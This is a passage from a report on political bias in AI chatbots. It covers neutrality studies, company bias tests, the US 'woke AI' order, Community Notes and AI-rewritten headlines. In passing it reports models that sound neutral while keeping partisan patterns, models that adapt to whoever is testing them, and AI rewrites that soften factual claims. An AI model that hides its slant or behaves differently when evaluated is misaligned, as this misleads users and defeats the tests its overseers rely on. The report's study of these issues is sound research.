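### Balanced answers

The simplest approach is to tell a chatbot to be neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tried this in their study of how Americans see slant in AI models. Harrison reports that asking the models to be neutral led them to use more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". People found these answers less biased and higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. The request reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab, and Republicans' interest in using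 the models again rose modestly.

A later study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports this result. It defines neutrality by how readers react, using the approval each answer gets from the two sides of an issue, *s*₁ and *s*₂. It first rules out any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral has the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

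The researchers chose 20 issues that turn on values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others were angry or one-sided. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the scale in the table, 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval, and 1 means strong approval.

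| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5.4's usual answers on the conservative side and 0.03 lower on the liberal side, which almost closed the gap between the two. People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than of answers that argued for their own side. Participants strongly disliked 4% of balanced answers, 7% of the models' usual answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

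This study groups people by their position on each issue rather than by party. A Republican who opposes the death penalty counts as liberal on that issue, so the results do not show how much balanced answers would change the party gap. People also rated the answers one at a time. When He, Horne and Nevo instead let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, most liberals and conservatives chose the one on their own side.

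Balanced answers did less well on some moral questions. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their side, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval also fell when the question was emotionally charged, as many political questions outside a study probably are.

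*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that training can make a model sound neutral while leaving partisan patterns inside it intact. The model in that study gave balanced responses to all 84 open-ended prompts, but a model cannot present both sides when a user demands a yes or no.

### Companies that test their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. A model receives two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democrats' health care policies and one to argue for Republicans'. Another model then judges whether the two responses are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. A model would score poorly if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

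Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions drew the models away from neutrality more than angry conservative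 ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, for example, up to 10% of political responses could be biased. The test also left out web search, so it could not detect the reliance on partisan websites that NewsGuard found.

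Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. A model may share the biases it is supposed to detect, and in his research, models often rated slant differently than Americans did. The public may also distrust a good score that a company gives its own product.

Anthropic tried to address the first problem by using GPT-5 as a second judge. It agreed with Claude on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Where the two differed, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

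The comparison between companies was also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with its standard background instructions, including one to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic disclosed this and published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test under other conditions. Stray and colleagues' complaint that company tests are proprietary therefore applies less to Anthropic. Their other objection, that these tests do not measure how people react, applies to both companies.

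Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, yet the people in Hall's 2025 study thought it leaned further left than any other major model. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax when asked, and still recommend the tax to someone who asks whether it is a good idea.

### Federal rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor. That December, according to DiGiuseppe and Robison, the administration announced that companies would have to measure political bias in the models they sell to the government. The rules do not directly cover the chatbots people use at home, but they could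 still affect them if a company prefers to train one model for both markets.

Supporters can cite the finding that even Democrats saw a left lean in most models as evidence that the problem is real. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that a shared lean could divide society into people who trust AI and people who do not. It also notes that companies can change a model's politics fairly cheaply with extra training. On this view, the government is a large customer asking for a product that serves everyone, and bias measurements would help it choose one.

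Critics doubt that the rules will produce neutrality. Brookings agrees that chatbots have leaned liberal, but warns that pressure to make them more conservative to please the administration would undermine trust. Hall noted in late 2025 that the administration had not explained how it would define ideological bias or avoid censorship.

Companies' motives have already drawn suspicion. Fortune (2025) described complaints of bias as a business risk for AI companies, and The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interpreted Anthropic's neutrality work as a response to political demands. Anthropic published its test four months after the order, but says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. A Democrat who knew only about the order might still assume the company had given in.

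A requirement to measure bias could also let a company choose whichever test conditions made its model look best. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found that GPT-5.5 looked far less one-sided without the *Washington Post*'s special instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models may also adapt to the person testing them, so an official whose questions revealed his politics might approve a model that behaves differently for other people.

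Government approval may not reassure many people. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 19% of adults were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if federal agencies had verified it, compared with 39% if it came from a nonpartisan source. Democrats have especially little confidence in the current government's ability to regulate AI.

Publicity about the rules could also lower Republicans' trust, because it repeats the claim that AI is biased against them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a strong warning that ChatGPT favored the other party reduced people's support for politicians using AI to gather policy information by 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment could measure the rules' effects by telling people that a chatbot had passed a neutrality test and randomly varying whether the tester was the Trump administration, the company or a panel from both parties.

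### Showing sources and methods

In AP-NORC's poll, 71% of respondents said an explanation of how information was gathered was extremely or very important to whether they considered it factual. Sixty-three percent said the same about including more than one viewpoint, and 56% about leaving out opinions. Only 21% said it mattered that they agreed with the information, but people may not notice or admit how much agreement affects them. In Stray and colleagues' study, readers most approved of answers that took their side.

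In the poll, 60% of respondents said they were very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, but only 9% were very likely to believe something because AI had verified it. A chatbot may therefore gain more trust by showing its figures and their sources than by saying it has verified an answer. The questions were about information in general, so the results do not show how people would react to a particular answer.

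Journalists have tried to earn trust by linking to documents, publishing corrections and explaining how they reported a story. Some have also written articles defending their profession. Pingree and colleagues found that such articles raised trust slightly, with the largest gain among Republicans and independents, so these articles might narrow the party gap a little.

A reporter can explain why she believed one witness over another. A chatbot can produce a similar explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Links are easier to check, but they can reduce trust if readers dislike the sources.

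Community Notes, a feature of X, takes a different approach. Users write notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of its published method is a model that predicts each rating:

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after allowing for the raters' viewpoints. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The system infers viewpoints from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their party.

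Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If everyone on the first side rates a note 1 and everyone on the second rates it 0, the model fits these ratings with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0. The note does not appear, even if 90% of its raters come from the side that likes it. If both sides rate the note 1, then *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5, and the note has a good chance of appearing.

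This makes it hard for one party to take over the system by supplying more raters. But when the sides cannot agree, X shows no note, so the most divisive claims may go without one. People on both sides can also agree on something false. A chatbot could not wait for raters before answering each question, although a company could use ratings of past answers to train it.

Companies might simulate readers with AI models to save time and money. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents, provided researchers check them against real ones.

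### Rewriting headlines for the other party

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. They tested whether AI could make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives by rewriting ten MSNBC opinion headlines and their short descriptions. They chose the ten that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones. For example, in the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The researchers showed 176 Republicans each headline in either its original or its new form, chosen at random. In the second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could restructure whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". Its version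 of the same headline described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination".

The researchers also had o3-mini simulate the participants, giving it each person's age, gender, race and attitudes. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Milder words, people | Milder words, simulated | Restructured, people | Restructured, simulated |
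|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline is trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Headline tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Shows bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |

Replacing words had no detectable effect on real readers, but restructuring the headlines did. Liberals, MSNBC's own side, also trusted the restructured headlines more, by 0.16 points. Conservatives' trust rose about 0.2 points more than liberals' did, which would narrow a gap between the two groups only slightly. The effect on trust was largest among people with little trust in the media, the group such efforts most need to reach.

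The simulated readers responded to the milder words even though real readers did not. Five other OpenAI models made the same mistake. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 produced some of the largest overestimates in the second experiment. Three models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the restructured headlines. A newsroom that tested its rewriting on these models would have wrongly concluded that the milder words worked.

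The experiments covered only headlines from one liberal outlet, read by people in an online survey. A reader who opened the article might find that its tone did not match the headline. Feroz and Kunst did not test the reverse case, in which AI rewrites Fox News for liberals.

### Deserved trust and softened facts

Restructuring can also change what a headline claims. When conservatives compared restructured headlines with the originals, they judged 38% of the time that factual claims had been added, removed or altered, compared with 24% for the milder wording. The civil rights headline originally said that a policy allowed discrimination. The new version said that some people thought so, which a conservative can accept without believing that the policy allows it. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how similar in meaning people thought the two versions were, so altered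 claims probably do not explain all of the gain in trust.

Trust is deserved when people trust accurate information more than inaccurate information. Suppose readers give true headlines an average trust rating of 4.0 and false ones 3.0. If rewriting the headlines raises the ratings to 4.4 and 3.4, trust has gone up, but readers are no better at telling true from false. Feroz and Kunst did not select headlines by accuracy, so they could not test whether this happened, and they warn that the same technique could make misinformation more believable.

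Balanced answers carry a similar risk. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more, and Gemini left the choice to the user. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall argues that models should present the main perspectives when a question depends on values, but give a clear answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Stray and colleagues included only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore do not show that a chatbot can be accurate on disputed facts and keep both sides' approval.

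However, a chatbot can challenge people's beliefs and still persuade them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the economists' view after ChatGPT argued against their mistaken beliefs. Researchers could test whether such answers also keep people's trust by having chatbots give some members of each party well-established facts that their side tends to reject, giving others vaguer answers, and comparing the two groups' trust.
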